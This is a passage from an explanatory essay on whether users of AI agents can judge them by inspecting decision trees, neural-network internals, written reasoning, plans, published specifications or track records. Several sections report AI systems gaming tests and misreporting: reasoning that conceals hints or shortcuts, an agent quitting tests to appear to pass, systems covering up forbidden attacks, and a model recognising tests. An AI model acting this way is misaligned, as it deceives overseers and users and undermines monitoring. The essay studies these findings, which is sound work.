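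Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, so it looks much worse for a convoy under attack than for a routine delivery. In 100 missions with this aid, a rise in the acceptance of good plans from 88% to 92% means about 3.2 more correct decisions. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the rejection rate for bad plans would have to fall by 16 percentage points to cancel the gain. If accepting a bad plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, a fall of 1.6 points is enough, and an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect it.

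Reviews of the wider literature disagree about how much transparency helps. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, who found a large improvement in accuracy, a medium improvement in speed, and more dependence on the automation. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average, though the studies varied and there may still be a benefit. Sargent and colleagues also counted confidence ratings and raw data as transparency, so the large effect they found isn't specifically an effect of showing people the system's decision procedure.

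### Practice, time and the task

Practice helps explain some of these differences. In Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment, 88 students each completed three blocks of 50 missions. Among those using a display in the first block, the fuller version made no difference. Among those using it in the last block, people with the fuller version were clearly better at telling good advice from bad, and faster. All of them had sat through a long training presentation before they began, so being told how to read the display was not enough, and they seem to have needed a hundred missions to learn how to use it.

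This may partly explain why crews new to whole-plant automation got nothing from its displays. It also suggests that short experiments underestimate what professionals could eventually gain.

A lack of time is harder to make up for. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide on each mission. A more transparent aid improved their accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. Doctors face the same problem on a longer timescale. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that some of them must make a "substantial time commitment" to understand a model and so come to trust it.

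Letting people decide when to look doesn't solve the problem either. Israelsen and Ahmed were concerned that users can choose when to inspect a readable procedure, and Tatasciore and colleagues tested a similar choice. Students who could call up the fuller display did so in only about 41% of missions, and 21 of the 88 students in the second experiment never used it. Having the choice made them no more accurate than having a fixed display. They looked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

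The user's task matters as well. Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted 17 experiments by what people had to do.

| Task | Experiments | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject an agent's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, no extra workload |
| Supervise an agent and take over when necessary | 5 | Mostly better performance, but worse with whole-plant automation |
| Only watch an agent | 6 | Unclear, as researchers rarely measured performance |

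People who have to judge an agent's proposal know when to look at its reasons and which decision they bear on, whereas people who watch an agent for an hour have to work out which moment matters. The pattern is tentative, because samples ranged from 10 to 176 people and 12 of the 17 experiments used laypeople. Van de Merwe and colleagues count four studies with experts, but two of those tested car drivers, leaving only the studies of nuclear operators and airline pilots.

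Seeing the agent's reasons most clearly helped people trust it appropriately when they judged one proposal at a time, had time to read the reasons and could compare them with something they knew independently. The escort vehicle's supervisor is in that position when she reviews a plan before departure and has her own reports about the pursuer. If she first opens the tree during a chase, her situation is closer to that of the crews in the whole-plant experiment.

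## What can users inspect when the agent is a neural network?

The escort vehicle's supervisor can read three rules, but many agents now in use have no such rules. The programs that book travel or write software mostly run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and produce their output one word, or part of a word, at a time. Anyone can download the weights of some of these models, so their decision procedure is technically open to inspection. But Israelsen and Ahmed's argument also requires the user to understand what she reads, and she can't understand the weights.

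### Why people can't read weights as rules

One artificial neuron is easy to follow. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total if this is positive:

output = max(0, w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + … + b)

With weights of 2 and −3, a constant of 1 and inputs of 4 and 1, the output is (2 × 4) + (−3 × 1) + 1 = 6. Large models do too many of these calculations for a person to follow. If a model used 10 billion weights to produce each part of a word, a reader doing one multiplication a second would need more than 300 years to work out the first part. She would then have an output the computer could have produced at once, and would still not know what the model does in other cases.

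A network's intermediate results are also long lists of numbers without labels, whereas the escort vehicle's tree refers to things a supervisor understands, such as pursuers and minutes. Anthropic, which builds neural networks, states on its research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Cammarata is more hopeful, and proposes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* the working hypothesis that a network's neurons are its readable building blocks and that researchers can now understand most of them, even in very large models. Some neurons respond to unrelated concepts. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary design problems, rather than to networks running short of neurons, as many had thought. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early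 image model were easy to interpret, but with later improvements to the design, 99–100% of them are.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found single neurons useful. The neurons they selected in language models generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than programs trained to detect it.

If Cammarata is right, researchers will benefit long before users do. Knowing what each neuron responds to is a bit like knowing every condition in a gigantic decision tree. Nobody could read a list that long before delegating a task, and it wouldn't show how the neurons combine to produce an action. Meanwhile, two laboratories have turned away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey's *Interpretability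 team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

*Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents* (Schwartz, Yaeli and Shlomov, 2023), an early proposal for language-model agents, recommended explaining in non-technical language how the algorithms work, and telling users what skills the agent has and how reliable it is at each. The information about skills could help users a lot. But a simple account of the algorithm, such as that the model repeatedly predicts the next word, would be equally true of an agent that books travel well and one that books it badly.

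Users can read some parts of these agents, because a language model can act only through the ordinary software around it. This software holds the agent's written instructions and a list of its tools, such as a program that searches for flights or one that pays for them. If the list has no payment tool, a user has good reason to expect that the agent won't spend her money, whatever the weights contain. The list is short and part of the agent's actual procedure. She can learn from it what the agent can attempt, but not when it will use a tool or how well. The list isn't an absolute limit either. Lindsey mentions cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

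### A readable copy of the network

Engineers can train a decision tree to imitate a network, a process called distillation. They run the network in many situations, record what it does and fit the tree to the records. They can then measure how often the tree and the network agree on new cases.

Suppose engineers do this for the hospital robot, and the tree agrees with the network on 95% of decisions. A nurse who follows the tree perfectly will predict most single decisions correctly, but the mismatches will add up over a long trip.

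A tree that usually agrees with the network can also differ from it in the cases that matter most for judging competence. If the network makes the wrong choice in 10% of cases, all of the tree's disagreements could be among them. The tree would then make the right choice in half of the cases where the network is wrong, and a nurse who studied the tree would not find those mistakes. The readable rules in the pneumonia project likewise missed patterns that the neural network had probably learned.

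The tree is least useful for recognising abnormal situations, because the 95% agreement with the network applies only to situations like the ones the engineers recorded. If none of the recorded corridors was flooded, nobody knows whether the tree would match the network in a flooded one, but the tree will still produce an output.

Engineers can avoid all of these problems by running the tree instead of the network, so that the tree is the agent's actual procedure. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama used a neural network to train a decision tree for a toy version of the video game Pong, and proved that the tree never loses. But the tree may perform worse than the network, as happened in the cooking game, where a neural network outscored the readable trees. And a tree that could handle any request a traveller might type would be far too big to read.

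A language model can also write a short program to do a task. Suppose a user wants her invoices sorted, and the model writes twenty lines of code that move each file into a folder by date. If she can read code, she can see exactly what will happen to the files, including any without a date. She still doesn't know how the model will handle other requests.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users can sometimes read them. A chain of thought is more plausibly part of the decision procedure than a distilled tree is, because the model writes it before the answer and each new word depends partly on the words before it. But the network also does a great deal of calculation for each word, and the text need not show any of it.

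Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added a hint about the answer to a question. If the model gave a different answer without the hint but matched the hint when it was included, the hint had presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a current model at the time, switched its answer to match a hint, its reasoning acknowledged using the hint only one time in four on average.

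Unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary questions, without an artificial hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that were separately asked paired questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Sometimes a model answered "yes" to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. The paper offers preliminary evidence that the models were biased towards one answer and made up the argument to fit. A user who asked only one of the questions would see a sensible argument and have no reason to doubt it.

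The rate of such contradictions reached 13% for some models in commercial use, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on the hint test, which counts how often the text leaves out an influence that the researchers put there. A model with few contradictions can therefore still leave out of its reasoning something that affected its answer.

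Another approach is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted mistakes into the steps of maths problems and had 13 models finish them. An arithmetic error cut the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, so these models evidently relied on the written steps. Unnecessary extra steps reduced their accuracy by at most 6%. Larger models lost much less accuracy after an arithmetic error. They may have detected and corrected the error, or they may have found the answer without using the written steps at all. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so a reader can't tell from this test whether a larger model's written steps contributed to its answer.

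Training can also make the text less informative. Google described an example in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. A small training run that wasn't part of any product included a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score in training without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

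If the 26% increase reflects a real increase in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the beginning, 89 of them mentioned in the reasoning, there would be 126 at the end, 80 of them mentioned. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking slightly fewer shortcuts when it was taking a quarter more. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The value of the reasoning depends on whether a company has followed this policy, which a user has no way of knowing.

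The agent's reasoning can still be useful. Naru News also describes 2025 OpenAI research on an agent that quit software tests early to appear to pass them. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. Incriminating reasoning is strong evidence of a problem, because a model is unlikely to produce it by accident, but harmless reasoning is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

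The written reasoning may also be getting less useful as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A capable model can do more of an easy task without writing anything down, so users see the least about the tasks the agent finds easy. Those tasks may still need the user's attention.

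Users often don't see the model's original reasoning text. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes developers' anger when Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries. A product manager replied that very few people who used the Gemini app read the reasoning. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google's team acknowledged that the original text could become essential as models do more while they reason, such as using tools. A summary may be easier for ordinary users to read, but it condenses text that is itself the model's account of its reasoning, and either may leave out an important step.

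The value of written reasoning also depends on what the user knows. A physician who can check the reasoning against the image, as in the radiology experiment, can judge the model's competence in that case. Reasoning is less useful for predicting what the model will do, since the steps behind one booking may not recur in the next. It can reveal an abnormal situation if the model writes, for example, that a flight search returned no results and it is guessing the price. But there may be a problem even if the text doesn't mention one.

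### A plan before the agent acts

An agent can also show its plan in advance, which gives the user time to read it, much as the escort vehicle's supervisor reviewed a route before approving or rejecting it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old language model, for six tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed. The flawed plans were all for the tasks that people considered riskier.

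Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plans, some could do both, and some could do neither. After seeing each plan, everyone said whether they trusted it to lead to the correct outcome. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could do neither.

| Task | Experts' view of the plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
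|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Between 79% and 94% of people trusted each of the six plans, although the share of successful outcomes ranged from 0% to 98%. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. By this measure, the 63 people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% if they had trusted all six plans.

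The currency plan shows how a plausible plan can mislead. The user wanted to make two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one exchange out. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the user had to remember it to notice the problem, because the plan itself looked complete.

The researchers' measure is a little unfair to participants. It counts anyone who trusted the credit card plan as wrong, although that plan worked 78% of the time. It also counts anyone who trusted the plan for Japan as right, although the trip nearly always went wrong. The Japan plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the user's request when it carried the plan out, so nobody could have found the mistake by reading the plan.

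A plan is therefore a real part of the agent's procedure, but not all of it. The model reads each step and then decides how to carry it out, and those decisions can be wrong even when the plan is right. A plan also seldom covers surprises. If a step says "Book a morning flight to Amsterdam" and no morning flights are left, the agent might book an afternoon flight, choose another airport or ask the user, and she can't tell from the plan which it will do.

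Being able to edit the plans didn't help people judge them. Editing raised the currency plan's average rating slightly, from 2.0 out of 5 to about 2.4, but it made all three sound plans worse. Approving each action had a clearer benefit in the Japan task, where the success rate rose from 6% to 23% when people could correct the agent's choice of itinerary. But people who did this were no better at judging whether the final outcome was right, and people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at it than others.

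Participants risked only small bonuses, and someone spending her own money might read more carefully. Current agents also make far fewer mistakes of this kind than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the mistakes that remain in their plans may be harder to find, and a user who rarely finds one will probably stop looking.

### A published specification

Companies also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) introduces the latest version of the best-known one, which reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In Lee and See's terms, this is information about purpose, which users rarely get from a distilled tree or a written plan.

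OpenAI uses the document to guide training, which may not fully succeed; the document isn't the model's decision procedure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), relays a Reuters report that, according to OpenAI, current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. A user who reads the document learns what the company is aiming for, but has to find out separately how close the model comes.

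The Model Spec's order of authority may be its most useful part for predicting what an agent will do. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on an OpenAI model and instructs it to offer only partner hotels. A traveller who asks for the cheapest room in town can learn from the document how the agent should settle a conflict between her request and the company's instructions. But she usually can't see those instructions, so she may not know that they limit what the agent offers her.

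The new version also relies more on models' judgement. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style and wants models to act sensibly in situations that their instructions don't cover. This may well make them better agents, since no list of rules could anticipate every request, but it also makes their behaviour harder to predict from the document. For example, a user can predict how an agent will handle payments of $99 and $101 much better from a rule that it must ask before every payment over $100 than from a value such as care.

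Worked examples could fill some of this gap. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises many of the document's details but complains that many of the new examples have answers that would be obvious for several reasons. They don't show the reader or the model what OpenAI wants in hard cases. This is a serious weakness for people who want to use the document to predict what an agent will do, because they don't need help with the easy cases.

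A user can't learn from the document how competent an agent is, and it gives her only indirect help with abnormal situations. If a model is supposed to be open about what it doesn't know, she may expect it to warn her when it can't handle a situation, but it can do so only if it detects the problem. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has similarly said that some organisations avoid AI where mistakes would be very serious because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour. A specification describes where those limits should be but doesn't put them in place.

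### Internal activity turned into text

The remaining substitute comes from inside the network. When a language model processes text, each stage produces a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers are part of the actual calculation, and researchers have started to translate them into words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of a model to do this. The first turns a list of activations into a short description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers:

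activations → description → reconstructed activations

Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original as closely as possible. If the second copy can recover the numbers from the description, the description must contain a good deal of information about them.

The description may not mean what it seems to mean. The two copies learn together, so they could in principle develop a private code. For example, the first copy might always write "harbour" when the model was processing a request about money. The second could learn to reconstruct the right numbers from that word, and the pair would score well while misleading every human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. But they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main examples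 with independent methods.

In one of those examples, the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating some situations as tests. It hadn't written this anywhere, so researchers couldn't have learned it from the visible output. This is close to what Israelsen and Ahmed hoped for, which was that a reader of the decision procedure would learn which situations the agent treats as normal. The result also matters for predictability, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside one.

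Other methods pick out single concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, the Jacobian lens, which shows which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Much of the improvement came from discarding noisy data and filtering out spurious concepts. The new version is better at finding the intermediate results that the model uses in its reasoning, but the need for a filter is a reason not to take the output at face value. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

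Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving more practical than explaining a network completely, and that Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on such tools. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They are also meant for the company's own staff, so a traveller who uses a booking agent can't run them. If the company showed her the output, she would be reading one language model's description of another's activations. An experiment with users would have to test whether that helps her rely on the agent in the right cases, but researchers have so far tested the tools on auditing tasks instead.

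For now, such tools may help users most if auditors use them to look for hidden problems before a company releases a model, much as Caruana and colleagues examined their pneumonia model before any doctor used it. In an automated test with a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, AI agents that had the descriptions were better at finding what was wrong with it than agents without them. If the traveller relied on such an audit, she would depend on the auditor's skill and honesty, which is structural assurance rather than something she learned by inspecting the agent.

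### What people infer from the answers

Most users will look at none of this and will judge a language model by what it writes to them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which researchers can calculate from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. People overestimated how accurate the answers were when they saw the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

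The researchers then matched the wording of the explanations to the model's confidence, hedging when confidence was low and using firmer language when it was high. For all three models in the study, people's confidence in the answers came closer to the models' true accuracy, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording gave them a reason to trust some answers more than others, which a plausible plan did not. Some of the gap between people's confidence and the models' accuracy remained, and the method depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to whether it is right.

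Honest wording about one answer doesn't tell a user how well the model will do on a different task. In 2024, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of people seeing how a model had answered one question and judging how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways that a program could learn to predict, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes mattered a lot, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes led people to trust it on questions it got wrong.

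Users' expectations of an agent would often be reasonable if the agent were a person. Someone who can plan a two-week trip through Japan can almost certainly add up the hotel bills. A language model may plan the trip well but add up the bills incorrectly, and a user who has only watched it plan has seen no sign that its arithmetic might be wrong.

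## Is a good track record enough without understanding?

A traveller who can't inspect a language model can still find out how often its bookings go wrong. People rely on many things they don't understand because those things have worked before, and some philosophers think a good track record can also justify relying on an opaque machine. If they are right, users may not need to see how an agent decides.

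### Following the reasoning or checking the results

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic trust, which comes from following an agent's reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which comes from its behaviour in tests or in use. A patient might trust a doctor intrinsically because the doctor cites respectable studies, or extrinsically because the doctor's diagnoses have usually been right.

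Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand how the agent actually reasons, and that this reasoning match her own idea of how someone should do the task. If she has no such idea, even a very simple procedure won't give her intrinsic trust. The nurse can follow the hospital robot's decision tree, but she doesn't know whether a 20% charge will get it back to the dock, so she meets only the first condition.

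Extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, the agent's record in use, or its score on test cases with known answers. Such evidence is good only if the cases resemble those the user will meet, conditions don't change much, and the score measures what the user cares about, since a test of a robot's speed doesn't measure whether it brings the right medicine.

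Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the agent's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company builds an accurate program with an attractive interface. A user who trusts the program because of its interface would trust it just as much if it became less accurate, so her trust is unwarranted even though the program is accurate. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust before and after making the agent better or worse.

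Trust can therefore be appropriate by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, experts agreed that people should promote only warranted trust in medical AI. This is sensible, because a doctor who trusts a program for how its screen looks will have no reason to trust it less when the program gets worse.

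A track record can sometimes provide the same knowledge as seeing how a model decides. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half of the time but does better for some groups than others. To add some numbers, suppose it is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the groups are equally large. A loan officer who knew this could follow the model for the first group, do the opposite for the second, and be right 90% of the time. The researchers present this as a benefit of explaining the model, but she could learn the same pattern from a record that listed the results for each group. A fair test of inspection would therefore compare it with a detailed record rather than a single success rate.

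### Aspirin and asthma

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understood. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Structural engineers know enough about materials and loads to explain why a bridge will stand. Medical theories are much less complete, so the results of a careful trial are often more reliable than the theory behind the treatment.

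Trusting a plausible theory can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting cancer and dying more often than those who didn't.

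London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is "a lethal prejudice" unless it brings patients some other benefit. Suppose an opaque program misses a disease in 5% of the patients who have it, and a readable program misses it in 8%. Among 1,000 such patients, the readable program would miss 30 more. Its supporters would have to show that being able to read it prevents at least as much harm as the additional missed cases cause. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against this charge.

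London doesn't think a high score is enough, however. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks testers have validated it for. He also wants testers to look for the conditions in which it fails, compare it with existing care in trials, and keep checking it afterwards. The comparison with drugs supports these demands, but it is imperfect because a company can change a program overnight, while an aspirin tablet is chemically the same as one made fifty years ago.

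London also interprets the pneumonia model differently from Caruana and colleagues, who saw its rule about asthma as a reason to prefer readable models. In his view, the model correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals normally provided, but it would have been a mistake to use it for a different task, deciding who needed that care. People could avoid this mistake without reading the model, by understanding the data and validating the model for the task.

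This is only partly convincing. Someone who knew how hospitals treated asthma could have spotted the problem, but without seeing the rule, she would have had little reason to think of asthma in particular. Tests on past patients would have confirmed the rule, because those patients had received intensive care. A trial in which hospitals followed the model might have exposed the problem only after they had sent patients with asthma home. The researchers found the problem by reading the rules, without putting anyone at risk.

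### Reliable processes

London's argument about medicine fits a more general view in philosophy called reliabilism. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, most people are justified in believing what they see, although few could explain how the eye and brain produce an image.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applied this view to computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to algorithms in general, including machine learning. On this view, a user is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. She doesn't need to be able to follow its steps.

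Durán doesn't equate reliability with a track record. A reliable algorithm is one that would usually give true results across a suitable range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. Three kinds of evidence can support this:

- **Technical performance**, such as accuracy and how well the algorithm copes with changes in its data
- **Scientific grounding**, meaning whether experts have built established knowledge into the algorithm
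- **Social scrutiny**, such as debate among scientists and attempts to repeat the results.

People have similar reasons to trust a microscope. Its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can accept or reject the users' reports.

Durán's main example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used about 1,850 photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions. Given one photograph from each group, the network would pick out the criminal about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Durán argues that this result doesn't justify believing that any particular person is a criminal, because the network doesn't use anything researchers know about crime, psychology and law.

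The conclusion is right, but it depends on knowing something about how the network decides. Durán can object that the network ignores other knowledge only because he knows it uses nothing but facial features, which he couldn't learn from the score alone. So computational reliabilism still requires some understanding, though from the experts who build and assess the algorithm rather than from its users. It is therefore less of an alternative to inspection than it first appears.

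Durán also argues that looking inside an algorithm can't justify its output, because using the functions that produced a result as evidence for it would be circular. That is true if a reader only confirms that the program ran as written. But the doctors and researchers who read the pneumonia model avoided this circularity by comparing its rules with what they knew about hospitals.

An algorithm may also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, though reporters found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of Watson's recommendations matched those of local doctors. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a more recent version of the theory, therefore treats reliability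 as a reason to use an output in a particular context, but a reason that further evidence can override.

If a doctor and a program disagree, computational reliabilism seems to imply that the doctor should defer to the program if it is more reliable. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that which one is more reliable may depend on whether they are compared across the whole population, the local community or patients with a particular disease. It can be hard to decide which of these comparisons matters. Suppose the program is right for 93% of patients under 80 and the doctor for 88%, but for older patients the program is right for 60% and the doctor for 80%. If one patient in ten is 80 or over, the program is right more often overall (89.7% against 87.2%), but a doctor who always deferred to it would make twice as many mistakes with her oldest patients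 as she would using her own judgment.

Separate figures for each age group would solve this problem, but patients also differ in many other ways, and the more closely a group matches a patient, the fewer past cases it contains. A hospital may have treated thousands of people over 80 but only three who also had asthma and a particular rare infection. With so few cases, the doctor has to rely on some understanding of which differences matter.

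### When conditions change

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that anyone who trusts an opaque model must also trust the whole database it was built from. Researchers found that one neural network for reading x-rays was using the word "portable" in the images, which described the x-ray machine rather than the patient. A network that relies on such a clue may do well at first but become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment.

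Rudin is too confident in claiming that an interpretable model, or even an explanation, would have prevented this kind of problem from going unnoticed. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians saw that a biased model was using irrelevant parts of the x-ray, and many still followed it. The researchers in Rudin's example also found the flaw even though the network was opaque.

Rudin also gives the example of an air-quality model from the company BreezoMeter, which Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other sources rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Because the model was secret, outsiders couldn't find out what had gone wrong. Conditions can change suddenly, and even a long record of correct ratings on ordinary days would have been little evidence of how accurate the model would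 be during a wildfire.

A detailed track record can help people predict how well an agent will perform after some changes in its conditions. The hospital robot from earlier sections completes 90% of its trips on dry floors and 50% on wet ones. If it moves to a hospital where half of its trips are on wet floors, a nurse with the separate figures can work out that about 70% will succeed. A nurse who knows only that 80% of all its trips succeeded in the old hospital will expect the same rate in the new one. But if the new hospital has carpets, neither nurse's figures will help much, because they don't include trips on carpet.

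Even if conditions stay the same, it takes a long track record to show that accidents are rare. To be 95% confident that the robot injures someone on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips, testers would need about 30,000 trips in a row without an injury, since 0.9999^30,000 is about 5%. If engineers updated the robot's software halfway through, the earlier trips might no longer count.

Updates can also make an agent worse for experienced users even when they make it more accurate. Hatherley describes a compatibility score, which Bansal and colleagues proposed:

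compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version got right)

Suppose the old version of an agent gets 80 out of 100 cases right and the new one gets 90. If the new version fixes 18 of the old mistakes but gets 8 cases wrong that the old one got right, its compatibility, the share of the old version's correct cases that it also gets right, is 72/80 = 0.9. A user who had learned which 80 cases she could leave to the agent will now rely on it wrongly in 8 of them. Bansal and colleagues found that such updates can sharply reduce the performance of people and programs working together, until the people learn how the new version behaves.

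Knowing how an agent decides can help when it has no track record. A supervisor who has read the escort vehicle's three rules knows that it will never back out of a blocked street by itself, even if the vehicle has never been in one. After an update, she can compare the new rules with the old ones before its first trip.

A user can correctly predict an autonomous vehicle's actions and still miss a danger such as jammed sensors. Similarly, people who could see how Goldstein and colleagues' price model worked often accepted its absurd prices. Rudin is right that an agent's procedure contains information that its track record lacks, but busy users may not find it.

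People who can read a model can easily see what it leaves out. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, but judges can't read its model. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for this themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. A judge who assumes that the score already covers the crime may give its seriousness too little weight.

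COMPAS is also evidence against London's assumption that readable models are less accurate. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information per person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, which makes the program less accurate in practice than in a test with clean data.

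Rudin argues that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age. In a project to predict power failures in New York, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team improved its predictions more by interpreting the results and correcting the data than by changing algorithms. For such problems, engineers should try a readable model before they accept an opaque one. But the argument is much weaker for an agent that has to interpret camera images or answer any request a traveller might type, and there the trade-off London describes between accuracy and explainability remains.

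### Knowing what it will do and knowing why

In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, Danks (2017) describes two ways to trust. He trusts his computer because he knows what it will do, including when it will break down, even if he doesn't know why. He trusts his wife because he understands her beliefs and values, although she sometimes surprises him. People can also trust someone in both ways at once.

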